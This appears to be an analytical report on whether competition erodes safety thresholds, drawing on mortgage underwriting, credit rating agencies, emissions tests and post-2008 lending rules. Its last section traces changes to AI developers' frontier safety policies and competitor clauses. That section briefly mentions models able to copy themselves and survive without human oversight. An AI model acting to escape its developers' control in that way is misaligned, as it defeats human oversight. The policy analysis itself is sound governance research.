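The agencies' reliance on old data falls between honest error and neglect. No agency could have had a long record of how loans without proof of income performed in a falling market. But the agencies could have required extra protection to allow for that gap, and both were profitable enough to buy more data and hire more analysts. Competition discouraged caution because a stricter agency lost deals. It explains less well why the agencies failed to invest in better models, a failure Raiter attributed to S&P's hold on more than nine-tenths of the market.

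## Comparing markets with more and less competition

Daniel Mudd described Fannie Mae as a company under pressure from competitors, while Frank Raiter thought S&P had neglected its mortgage model because it had so little to fear from its competitors. Economists test such claims by comparing cities, industries or firms that faced more competition with others that faced less. These comparisons can mislead because competitors don't enter markets at random. If a new lender enters a city because it expects house prices to rise there, and the existing lenders expect the same, they will all lend more freely even if none of them influences the others. Each study's reliability therefore depends mostly on why competition changed.

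### New lenders in a city

Dell’Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, used more than 50 million mortgage applications from 2000 to 2006 to see how existing lenders reacted when new ones entered a metropolitan area. They estimated

existing lenders' denial rate = area effect + year effect + β × newcomers' share of applications + controls.

The area effect accounts for permanent differences between places, and the year effect accounts for changes in national conditions such as interest rates. The controls include house prices, incomes, unemployment, the number of lenders and the number of applications.

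Among subprime lenders, β was −0.149. If newcomers took 10 percent of an area's subprime applications, existing lenders denied about 1.5 fewer applicants per hundred than their usual 51. Newcomers took an average of 8 percent in the year they arrived, which implies 1.2 fewer denials per hundred. The estimate covers only the year of entry, and the effect could have built up over several years. Among prime lenders, β was −0.023 and only marginally significant.

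The newcomers could generally borrow more cheaply. Interest cost them 2.7 percent of what they owed, compared with 2.9 percent for existing lenders, a difference of about $270 a year on the average subprime loan of 2006. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues infer that smaller local lenders had to cut their standards to keep their customers.

The main threat to this inference is that lenders choose where to enter. Entry was almost uncorrelated with existing lenders' earlier denial rates, so newcomers weren't simply picking cities where many good applicants had been refused. But newcomers and existing lenders could have been reacting to the same expected boom.

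Areas with more lenders also had lower subprime denial rates, by about 3 percentage points for a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of lenders. This relationship remains when the researchers adjust for applicants' incomes and other characteristics, though their data contain no credit scores. But when they use migration between cities to isolate changes in the number of subprime applications, the estimate changes sign and is no longer statistically significant.

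The published version, *Credit booms and lending standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2012), emphasizes fast-growing demand for loans, and its abstract does not mention new lenders entering the market. This emphasis is closer to Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's model, in which a rush of new applicants, rather than new banks, makes it profitable to stop screening. The two versions give only moderate support to the idea that new lenders led existing lenders to loosen their limits, and the estimated effect is small.

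### When national banks escaped state laws

A change in the law gives a better test, because no lender chose where it would apply. Many states had passed anti-predatory-lending laws that restricted loan features such as prepayment penalties, which charge borrowers for paying off a loan early. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) exempted national banks from these laws, but state banks and independent mortgage companies still had to obey them.

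Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, found that the share of the exempted banks' loans with prepayment penalties rose by about 14 percentage points relative to other lenders, in a sample where the average was about 30 percent. The exempted banks' borrowers had credit scores that averaged 40 points lower than before. Poorly performing banks used the exemption more, as one would expect from Keeley's argument about charter value.

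Those results show the effect of deregulation. To find the effect of competition, the researchers looked at the lenders still bound by state law. In counties where national banks had a large market share before 2004, these lenders became about 7 percentage points more likely to make adjustable-rate loans. They also became 4 to 5 points more likely to make interest-only loans and loans with deferred amortization, whose early payments barely reduce the debt or even let it grow. None of this happened in counties where national banks had a small market share. The loans these lenders made in the more competitive counties after the exemption were also 3.5 points more likely to default.

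The lenders obeyed the state laws and took the extra risk through loan features the laws did not cover. An inspector who checked only the features named in the law would therefore have found no erosion. On a $200,000 loan at 6 percent over 30 years, for example, the ordinary payment is about $1,199 a month, while an interest-only payment is $1,000. A lender that could not match a national bank's prepayment penalty could still win the customer with a payment $199 lower. The published version, *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), adds that these lenders attracted borrowers with teaser rates, which are low introductory interest rates.

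Counties where national banks were strong may have differed from other counties in ways that made risky loans more popular after 2004. To reduce this problem, Di Maggio and colleagues compared similar counties in states with and without the laws, and the results held. Any rival explanation would therefore have to involve something that raised demand for these loans in 2004 mainly where national banks were strong and the state had such a law. The study is the best evidence in the mortgage record that one lender's looser limit led its competitors to take more risk. The rule changed for some lenders but the number of lenders did not, so the study does not measure the effect of having more competitors.

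Earlier waves of bank deregulation brought in new competitors. *Deregulation, Market Structure, and the Demise of Old-School Banking* (Bisetti, Karolyi and Lewellen, 2019) uses a measure of state deregulation that separates new competition from new opportunities to invest. It finds that banks facing more competition paid more for deposits, earned less and took more risk. *Bank Competition and Information Production* reports that after deregulation, existing banks cut back on gathering information more than new banks did, apparently to discourage rivals from poaching their borrowers. It also reports that borrowers became more likely to violate the terms of their loans.

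Such studies measure the effects of new competition, which may differ from those of long-established competition. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, by Akins, Li and colleagues, points out that deregulation disrupts established banks and lets in untested ones. Lending could become less stable for a while even if a competitive market is safer in the long run.

### Fitch's growth in corporate bonds

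Fitch had been rating bonds for most of the twentieth century but was much smaller than Moody's and S&P until it recapitalized in 1989 and began merging with other agencies in 1997. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. In real estate, its average share rose from 17 percent in the late 1990s to 42 percent in the early 2000s, but in air, water and road transport it rose only from 12 to 15 percent.

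Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study the two established agencies, S&P and Moody's. Where Fitch's share grew more, their ratings moved closer to AAA and became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the test, the three-year default rate of firms below investment grade was 7.7 times that of investment-grade firms where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times where it was high. Investors could therefore learn much less about default risk from the grade where Fitch's share was high.

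Becker and Milbourn tried to rule out other explanations. Fitch did not grow faster in industries that were borrowing more or becoming more profitable. Accounting figures predicted defaults at least as well where Fitch was strong, so those industries weren't harder to judge. Issuers could rarely shop for better ratings by dropping an agency, because S&P and Moody's rated more than 99.95 percent of the bonds that Fitch rated. The researchers also ran tests using only the part of Fitch's growth that they could predict from its 1995 share, because later events could not have affected that share. But industries where Fitch started small may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their later ratings.

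One possible reason for the decline is that Fitch reduced the future business that S&P and Moody's could expect to gain from a reputation for accuracy. If so, they expected less profit than they would have without Fitch, even though the market as a whole was booming. Moody's revenue rose almost fivefold between 1997 and 2007.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They found no relationship between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after accounting for industry characteristics that the data do not record. For example, an industry whose sales gradually become steadier might deserve higher ratings, and investors might also become more willing to accept a newer agency there. Ratings and Fitch's share would then rise together even if S&P and Moody's had not relaxed their standards.

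This leaves doubt about whether corporate ratings were inflated. It is a weaker explanation for why ratings predicted default less well where Fitch had a large market share, though unrecorded differences between industries could affect that result too.

A new rating agency can also loosen a threshold even if the existing agencies don't change their ratings. Until July 2005, Lehman Brothers' bond index classified a bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings, so a bond rated BBB-minus (the lowest investment grade) by one agency and BB-plus (the highest junk grade) by the other counted as junk. Lehman then added Fitch and used the middle of the three ratings. The middle rating can never be below the lower of the first two, so compared with the old rule, a Fitch rating could lift a bond into investment grade but could not push one out. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann found that issuers'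 additional ratings mattered mainly for regulatory purposes and added little information about credit quality.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. Ratings are generally stricter where the global agencies have more market power, according to HKUST's *Market Power and Credit Ratings Globally and Japan* (2023), a summary of a worldwide study. S&P's ratings of Japanese firms rose relative to its ratings in other countries after a Japanese competitor, JCR, won official recognition in the United States. But JCR's market share then fell from about 70 to 60 percent, so the recognition may not have made the Japanese market more competitive.

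For government bonds, the effect of competition depends on which competitor is growing. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after the smaller agency DBRS did. DBRS seems to have used relatively lenient ratings to win business, so S&P and Moody's did not simply copy its approach.

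### Emissions tests and the station next door

Vehicle inspections provide a cleaner test of whether a firm applies a limit less strictly when its customers can go elsewhere. The law sets the emissions limit, and the driver chooses the station. A station has no right to relax the limit, so passing a car that should fail cannot be recalibration. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analyzed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

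A hypothetical example shows why the second result matters. Suppose a regular customer is worth $300 in future inspections and repairs, and passing a dirty car carries an expected penalty of $100. If the nearest competitor is far away, a driver whose car fails has a 20 percent chance of switching stations, so failing the car costs the station an expected $60 and it has no reason to cheat. With several competitors nearby, the chance is 60 percent and the expected cost rises to $180. The station now gains by passing the car, even though the penalty is the same.

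The main alternative explanation is that stations cluster where people own newer and cleaner cars, which would raise pass rates without any cheating. The fact that stations lose customers whose cars they fail doesn't rule this out, but it is direct evidence that strict stations lose more business when rivals are nearby. Bennett and colleagues argue that the problem is worse where rules restrict price competition, because stations that can't lower their prices can still attract customers with an easier test.

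### A stricter newcomer

Competition had the opposite effect when S&P began rating insurance companies. In *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*, Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) first model a rating agency with no competitors. It puts companies of different quality into the same grade, which leaves room for a newcomer with a different scale. The newcomer targets the better companies within each grade and sets stricter standards than the existing agency.

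Suppose the existing agency gives an A to every insurer whose chance of failing in a year is between 0.2 and 1 percent, and customers assume each has a risk of 0.6 percent. An insurer with a risk of 0.3 percent would gain from a second rating, issued by a new agency, that only insurers below 0.4 percent can get. An insurer with a risk of 0.9 percent would not apply. The new agency therefore earns its fees by being strict, since a lenient rating would offer the strongest insurers nothing.

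S&P's entry fits this prediction, but the insurers that sought its rating were a self-selected group. The result also concerns S&P's own standards. An insurer that barely qualified for its grade from the existing agency could keep it, so S&P's strictness gave customers better information without necessarily raising the minimum standard for insurers.

The model also suggests why the same thing did not happen with mortgage securities. An insurer cannot easily change its quality to suit a grade, so each grade contains some companies that are clearly better than others. A securitizer sizes its AAA slice to fit the agency's limit and has no reason to make it smaller. So few AAA slices have a safety margin worth advertising, and a stricter agency only makes the slice smaller. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) reaches a related conclusion in theory, that markets with many small firms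 can resist misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by finding a niche.

### An agency that investors pay

Unlike the large agencies, Egan-Jones charges investors for its ratings. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in the company's credit risk. According to the CFA Institute's summary of the study (2014), the market also reacted more strongly to S&P's rating changes, which suggests that the changes gave investors more new information.

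The main weakness of the comparison is that Egan-Jones chooses which companies to cover. Egan-Jones might start covering a company because investors have become worried about it, and S&P might watch that company more closely for the same reason. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that any new competitor makes an established agency careless.

The improvement probably did not come from a stricter standard at Egan-Jones. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with three agencies that issuers pay. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. Egan-Jones did update its ratings more often, so an outdated S&P rating could look wrong within months, well before the company defaulted.

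### What decides the direction

The five cases below differ in who picks the firm that applies the limit and in how quickly a lenient decision comes to light.

| Market | Who picks the firm | What that party wants | When leniency shows | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime loans | Borrower or broker | Approval | Often after a year or more, and later while prices rise | Looser |
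| Emissions tests | Driver | A pass | Rarely | Looser |
| Corporate bonds, as Fitch grew | Issuer | A high rating | After years | Looser or no change (disputed) |
| Insurance companies, as S&P entered | Insurer | To stand out from weaker insurers | After years | Stricter newcomer |
| Corporate bonds covered by Egan-Jones | Investor | Early warning | When the two ratings diverge | More responsive S&P ratings |

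Who pays for a rating is a poor predictor of the outcome. Companies paid for their own ratings both when Fitch grew and when S&P started rating insurers, yet the results differed. Investors may not want accurate ratings either, since a fund that already owns a bond may prefer not to see it downgraded. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that investors' preferences are likely to bias the ratings they pay for, although scrutiny by the rated company's own investors can offset this.

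It matters more whether the party who picks the firm gains from strictness. A driver with a dirty car never does, and neither does an applicant who wants a larger loan. A strong insurer does, because a good rating from a strict agency is worth paying for if weaker companies can't get one. The companies Egan-Jones rates have no say in choosing it, so they can't make it more lenient by threatening to take their business elsewhere, as bankers did with S&P and Moody's over mortgage securities.

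Quick feedback helps even when customers choose for themselves. Outside finance, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* reports that firms under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Firms that engaged in misconduct did worse in their markets afterward, but only where they faced competition. An injury happens at a known workplace on a known day, so customers, employees and managers can connect it to the firm responsible. Nobody can trace dirty air to one inspection station, and rising house prices hid careless mortgage lending for years.

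These conditions are less certain than the best individual results because they come from comparing a handful of markets that also differ in regulation, pricing and number of firms. Slow feedback alone does not explain the pattern, since insurers seldom fail and S&P was still strict with them.

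## Whether the limits held after 2008

After the crash, Congress and federal regulators wrote some lending limits into law. This provided a second test of whether competition erodes limits, because a lender can't loosen a legal limit to match a rival, as it can its own. The rule that lenders must check a borrower's income has lasted. The numerical limits have changed considerably, and regulators ordered or approved most of the loosening, usually to widen access to credit.

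### Tighter lending after the crash

Before 2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought loans with debt-to-income ratios of up to 65 percent. Loans with ratios above 45 percent reached a third of Fannie Mae's purchases in 2007, according to *An Overview of Enterprise Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2019), from the Office of Inspector General of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates and controls both companies. By early 2010, both had cut the limit to 50 percent. Fannie Mae also added an overlay, an extra condition on top of its software's risk assessment, for ratios between 45 and 50 percent. Loans in that range made up only 7 percent of its purchases in 2011.

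Fannie Mae enforced the new limit. Auditors examined about 6.4 million loans that the company acquired from 2015 to 2017 and found that fewer than one in a thousand had a ratio above 50 percent. Exceptions had been routine at Countrywide before the crash.

*Underwriting Standards, Loan Products and Performance* (Courchane, Kiefer and Zorn, 2013) reports that the subprime market had almost disappeared and the 30-year fixed-rate loan had taken over nearly the whole market. It concludes that the changes made another foreclosure crisis less likely but did significant harm to people with small down payments or poor credit histories. That harm became the main argument for loosening the limits again.

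### The 43 percent line

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires a lender to make a reasonable, good-faith judgment that the borrower can repay. Under the rule that put this requirement into effect in 2014, a lender gets strong protection from lawsuits for making a "qualified mortgage", which can't have features such as interest-only payments. The borrower's debt-to-income ratio also could not exceed 43 percent.

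But the rule's 43 percent limit did not apply to loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac would buy. A loan with a ratio of 49 percent could still be a qualified mortgage if it met the companies' own standards, which capped the ratio at 50 percent. This higher limit applied to a large part of the market. The Urban Institute, a think tank, estimated that the exemption led to 3.3 million additional mortgages between 2014 and 2018, The Real Deal (2019) reported.

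The exemption was due to end in January 2021. In December 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which wrote the rule, replaced the 43 percent debt-to-income limit with a price test, and lenders had to comply from October 2022. A typical first mortgage now qualifies if its annual percentage rate is less than 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark for prime loans. If the benchmark is 7 percent, the loan's rate must be below 9.25 percent. The lender must still verify income and debts, but the rule no longer caps the debt-to-income ratio.

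The argument for the price test is that a loan's interest rate reflects everything the lender knows about the risk, while the debt-to-income ratio predicts default rather poorly. But the rate reflects risk only if lenders charge for it. The bank that Jiang and colleagues studied charged low-documentation borrowers little extra, although they fell behind on payments far more often. Requiring the bank to verify income would have stopped those loans, but a price test alone would have done little to stop them. Competition also pushes interest rates down, so more loans can pass the test in a boom without becoming any safer. The change was partly recalibration, because there was evidence for it, but the new limit is likely to weaken as lenders compete harder.

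### Risk retention and its exemption

Dodd-Frank also required securitizers to keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk of the loans they pool. The final rule lets them keep either 5 percent of every slice or the most junior slice, and how much the requirement deters them depends on which they choose. Suppose a $180,000 loan has an expected loss of $9,000 and selling it brings a $4,000 profit. A securitizer that keeps 5 percent of every slice expects to lose $450, which is small compared with the profit. If it keeps the most junior slice instead, it could bear nearly all of the $9,000.

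The law let regulators exempt especially safe mortgages from the retention rule. In 2011 they proposed to exempt only loans with a down payment of at least 20 percent and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 36 percent. Lenders and housing groups objected that this would shut out too many buyers, and the final rule of 2014 exempted every qualified mortgage. Because the exemption depends on the definition of a qualified mortgage, the price test loosened it too, without any change to the text of the retention rule. A loan with 5 percent down and a ratio of 48 percent would have failed both limits in the 2011 proposal, but its securitizer can now sell all of the risk.

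Securities that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee are exempt while the government controls the companies, although the companies bear the credit risk themselves. The industry pressed together for the broad exemption, which is different from one firm loosening its standards to match a rival. A legal limit keeps firms from losing business to rivals with looser standards, but it gives all of them a reason to lobby against it.

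### Desktop Underwriter and the 50 percent ratio

According to *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality* (Rahman, 2024), Fannie Mae had added its overlay because pre-crash income and debt figures were too unreliable for its model. Until mid-2017, its Desktop Underwriter software turned down about half the applications with debt-to-income ratios between 45 and 50 percent, compared with about a tenth of those below 45. In April 2017, FHFA ordered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to stop rejecting loans solely because of a ratio of up to 50 percent. Fannie Mae removed the overlay that July. The table shows loans with ratios above 45 percent as a share of each company's purchases.

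| | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6% | 9.3% |
| Fourth quarter of 2017 | 19% | 15% |
| Second quarter of 2018 | 26% | 18% |
| Fourth quarter of 2018 | 26% | 18% |

The increase was much larger than expected. Fannie Mae had reported that the overlay made only 3 to 4 percent of recent applications ineligible. FHFA attributed the increase to rising house prices and interest rates, which left buyers with heavier debts. Some of it may also have occurred because borrowers no longer had to document extra income to get below 45 percent.

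The loans also became riskier in other ways. Among Fannie Mae's purchases with ratios above 45 percent, the share with credit scores below 680 rose from 8.5 percent in early 2017 to 13.8 percent a year later. Private mortgage insurers, which cover part of the loss when a borrower with a small down payment defaults, reacted first. Five of the six announced that from March 2018 they would not insure loans that combined a ratio above 45 percent with a score below 700. Fannie Mae tightened its software that March and again in December.

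Competition between Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac affected how the risk spread. More than half of the loans Freddie Mac bought had gone through Fannie Mae's software, so Fannie Mae's change loosened Freddie Mac's standards too. Freddie Mac found that its own software would have rejected many of the riskier loans, and it gave some lenders a tool to check for such loans before selling them. FHFA and Fannie Mae observed that the tool in effect shifted some of those loans to Fannie Mae. Lenders could still take a loan to the company with the looser limit, even though FHFA controlled both.

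Rahman tested whether the overlay had been keeping out bad loans. The study compares counties by the share of applications that went through Desktop Underwriter in 2016, before the change:

approval rate = county effect + state-and-year effect + β × (Desktop Underwriter share × after the change) + controls.

The estimate of β was about 5 percentage points, which is the predicted rise in the approval rate in a county where every application used the software. At the software's actual market share, the approval rate rose by about 2.3 points, from an average of 72.6 percent. Yet after the change, the difference in delinquency within two years between loans with ratios above 45 percent and loans with lower ratios was not statistically significant. The same was true among borrowers who faced the largest increases in unemployment.

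This is the best evidence of recalibration in the lending record since 2008, but it is limited because house prices were rising, which keeps defaults low. The insurers and the 2018 updates had also screened out some of the riskiest combinations, so the results don't show how the rules of July 2017 would have performed on their own. Freddie Mac reported that its high-ratio loans from 2017 and 2018 were doing worse than its other loans, while Fannie Mae said its own were doing as well as it had expected or slightly better. Both can be right if Fannie Mae had expected its high-ratio loans to do somewhat worse than its other loans. The companies tracked the new loans separately and tightened the rules when the mix worsened, which lenders in 2006 rarely did.

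Fannie Mae announced a fee for high ratios in January 2023, postponed it in March and withdrew it in May, before it took effect, according to the change log in its *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026).

### The end of the 620 minimum

In November 2025, Fannie Mae stopped requiring a credit score of at least 620 for loans that go through Desktop Underwriter. Freddie Mac had made a similar change earlier that year, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025). Fannie Mae replaced the number with a "minimum credit risk standard" that the software derives from the borrower's credit report, according to its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025). Bill Pulte, the director of FHFA, called the change a "small or nothing deal for underwriting" (quoted in Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*).

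Pulte may be right. The 620 minimum was a separate cutoff added to a model that already weighed the borrower's credit record, and Freddie Mac's early tests had shown that a good model could do better than such rules. But anyone could check whether a loan met the 620 minimum, while Fannie Mae does not disclose its algorithm. Its notices about the change contain no default rates for the borrowers it would newly accept. Fannie Mae kept minimum scores for loans that humans underwrite. The loans made since the change are at most about a year old, too young to show whether it recalibrated the safety threshold or eroded it.

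Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) also made a less noticed change. Lenders promise that a loan file lists all the borrower's debts, but for certain approved loans Fannie Mae will no longer enforce that promise for non-mortgage debts. Suppose a borrower earns $6,000 a month and reports debt payments of $2,940, a ratio of 49 percent. Just before closing, she takes out a $450-a-month car loan, and the lender misses it. Her true ratio is 56.5 percent, well over the limit. The lender must still count any debt it finds and check its files after closing, but it now has less to lose by missing one.

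### Two credit scores and one price list

For decades, the two companies accepted scores from a single model, now called Classic FICO. In 2022 FHFA approved two newer ones, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, and planned to require both on every loan. According to FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026), lenders may instead choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 for each loan, and FICO 10T is not yet in use. All approved lenders have had this choice since September 9, 2026.

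Letting the lender pick one score allows the kind of shopping described in models of rating agencies. Requiring both would amount to disclosure, because the lender could not hide the worse score from the companies. Some restrictions apply to the choice. The lender must use the same model for every borrower on a loan, and Fannie Mae's *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026) requires a VantageScore from all three credit bureaus.

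Since Desktop Underwriter no longer has a minimum score, a scoring model that rates a borrower higher mainly lowers the fee that Fannie Mae charges. Fannie Mae's September price list set the VantageScore bands 20 points higher than the FICO bands, so a VantageScore of 708 carried the same fee as a FICO score of 688. Both companies dropped this adjustment starting October 1. *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) cites borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. The table shows Fannie Mae's fees for such a borrower on a $300,000 home purchase loan with a loan-to-value ratio of 80 percent.

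| Score used | Fee rate | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| FICO 642 | 2.250% | $6,750 |
| VantageScore 708, with the 20-point adjustment | 1.750% | $5,250 |
| VantageScore 708, since October 1 | 1.375% | $4,125 |

Even the adjustment could not have removed the advantage of picking. Suppose the VantageScore is higher than the FICO score by an average of μ points, and this gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ. A lender that always uses the higher score gains, compared with using FICO alone, an average of

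μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. If μ is 20 and σ is 30, the gain is about 25 points. Subtracting 20 points from every VantageScore brings μ to zero, but the lender still gains 12 points, because it uses the VantageScore only when that score is higher.

Milliman, an actuarial firm, warns of the same bias. It says lender choice could leave the companies with more risk within each score band and lower fees for bearing it. The companies could raise all their fees to compensate, but this might drive borrowers away. In *Credit Allocation Shifts as a Result of Lender Choice*, Rossi (2026) analyzed 200,000 loans and found that higher fees could push borrowers with scores of 660 to 740 toward government-insured loans and those above 760 toward private securities.

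Supporters of the second score have a good case for competition among score sellers. Pulte says FICO has raised its price by 1,800 percent since 2020. FHFA considers the newer models better at predicting default, partly because they can use records of rent payments. VantageScore 4.0 passed Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's accuracy tests, and the two companies have published its past scores for tens of millions of loans. A borrower whose VantageScore is much higher than her FICO score may be safer than the FICO score suggests.

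That argument supports using VantageScore, but not letting lenders choose after seeing both scores. Many lenders can do this. Bolivar reports that Pennymac, a large lender, requires both scores for every borrower on the VantageScore loans it buys from other lenders. In September 2026, 37 percent of conventional applications in Desktop Underwriter included a VantageScore. Sexton (2026), in *The big interview*, reports United Wholesale Mortgage's estimate that roughly a quarter of brokers were using it. The score spread quickly, but these figures don't measure how often lenders picked it because it was higher.

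Dropping the 20-point adjustment looks more like erosion than any other change to lending limits since 2008. Pulte said that lenders and consumers had asked for it and that two price lists made "zero sense", but neither reason concerns risk. Three weeks earlier, the companies had opened VantageScore to all lenders with the adjustment in place. Fannie Mae's rules for mortgage insurers still treat the scores separately. *Private Mortgage Insurer Eligibility Requirements Guidance 2026-01* (Fannie Mae, 2026) introduced specific asset requirements for insured loans with a VantageScore, effective September 30. Private firms have been more cautious, as the mortgage insurers were in 2018. *As new credit score models hit RMBS, investors want performance data* (Nunes, 2026) reports that Fitch will rate a pool of mortgages only if loans with alternative scores make up 10 percent or less of it.

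### Rating agencies after the reforms

Reforms of credit ratings tried both to reduce conflicts of interest and to encourage competition. A 2006 law had made it easier for new agencies to win official recognition, on the grounds that more competition was in the public interest. In 2008 and 2009, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) barred staff who determine ratings from discussing fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation*. It also opened the data behind structured securities to agencies that the issuer had not hired, so that they could publish their own ratings. This could weaken ratings shopping, because an agency that an issuer had turned away could still publish a stricter rating. But issuers still chose and paid the agencies behind about 99 percent of outstanding ratings.

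In 2011 S&P loosened its standard for securities backed by commercial mortgages, which depended on the debt service coverage ratio, a property's income divided by its loan payments. S&P told investors that it calculated the payments one way but used a more lenient method to rate six deals. For example, a property that earns $1.2 million has a ratio of 1.2 if the agency assumes payments of $1 million. If the agency instead averages that $1 million with actual payments of $800,000, the ratio rises to 1.33 and the deal needs less credit enhancement. The SEC concluded that S&P had loosened the criteria to win business and obscured the change. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay the SEC more than $58 million and to stop rating most new deals of this kind for a year. The standard had clearly eroded within three years of the crash, when the agency's reputation was already badly damaged.

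Studies of ratings since the crisis have found that standards loosened in one market and tightened in another. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* (Flynn and Ghent, 2018) found that agencies new to rating structured securities gave higher ratings than the established ones, and that the established agencies became more generous as the newcomers gained market share. For corporate bonds, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found that ratings became lower after Dodd-Frank but also less informative, with more false warnings of default. Agencies that face greater legal risk may protect themselves by being too strict.

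The newest concern is private credit, loans that investment funds and other nonbank lenders make directly to companies. In 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, warned that American life insurers' growing use of small rating agencies for these loans could lead to inflated ratings. Insurers must hold more capital against investments with lower ratings, so here the investor also gains from a lenient rating. Many of these ratings are private, so other investors and rival agencies can't easily challenge them.

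## What AI companies' published thresholds say, and how they have changed

The leading AI companies publish their deployment thresholds in documents called frontier safety policies, whereas nobody outside Freddie Mac could read the rules in its underwriting software. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, released the first policy in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised theirs, so anyone can compare what they promised in each version.

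### From a capability to a safeguard

In most of the policies, the company names a capability level, tests models for it, and promises certain safeguards if a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then secure the model against theft and protect it against misuse before outside customers can use it. A model is Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

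Some thresholds contain numbers. One test for Critical self-improvement is whether AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. If a generation took 20 weeks in 2024, the threshold would be four weeks.

OpenAI had not written the safeguards for its Critical level when it published its framework. Anthropic's early policies also left the safeguards for its upper levels largely undefined. A promise to pause until such safeguards exist is less strict than it sounds, because the company decides later what they will be.

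### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. But the policy also had a competitor clause, a provision that lets a company change its safeguards according to what rival developers do.

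*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research organization GovAI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), quotes the 2023 clause as requiring an "extreme emergency" before Anthropic could loosen its restrictions. The example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then urge the US government to regulate.

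The October 2024 revision also stopped automatically requiring stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help, and required only further evaluation. It lengthened the maximum gap between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because Anthropic had found that the shorter interval favored frequent tests over thorough ones.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which protects model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the change extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that would-be weapon makers were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it, and that few employees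 could steal it anyway. Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it, when it activated ASL-3 safeguards, though the timing does not prove its argument wrong.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and drops the general promise to pause. The table shows how each version's competitor clauses would apply to a model whose safeguards fall short.

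| Situation | 2023 | October 2024 to early 2026 | Version 3.0 onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Pause | Pause | Delay until a strong argument shows that catastrophic risk is contained, or the lead disappears |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Pause, or lower the required safeguards | No promise to delay |
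| Nobody knows how good a close rival's safeguards are | Pause | Pause | No promise to delay |

The last row shows the least obvious change. Anthropic once needed reason to believe that a rival was careless before it could relax its requirements, but now it has to wait only if it has strong evidence that every close rival is careful. Developers often keep their safeguards secret, so Anthropic will often be unsure how careful they are. The promises in the last column cover only models that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises at least its existing ASL-3 protections, whatever its rivals do.

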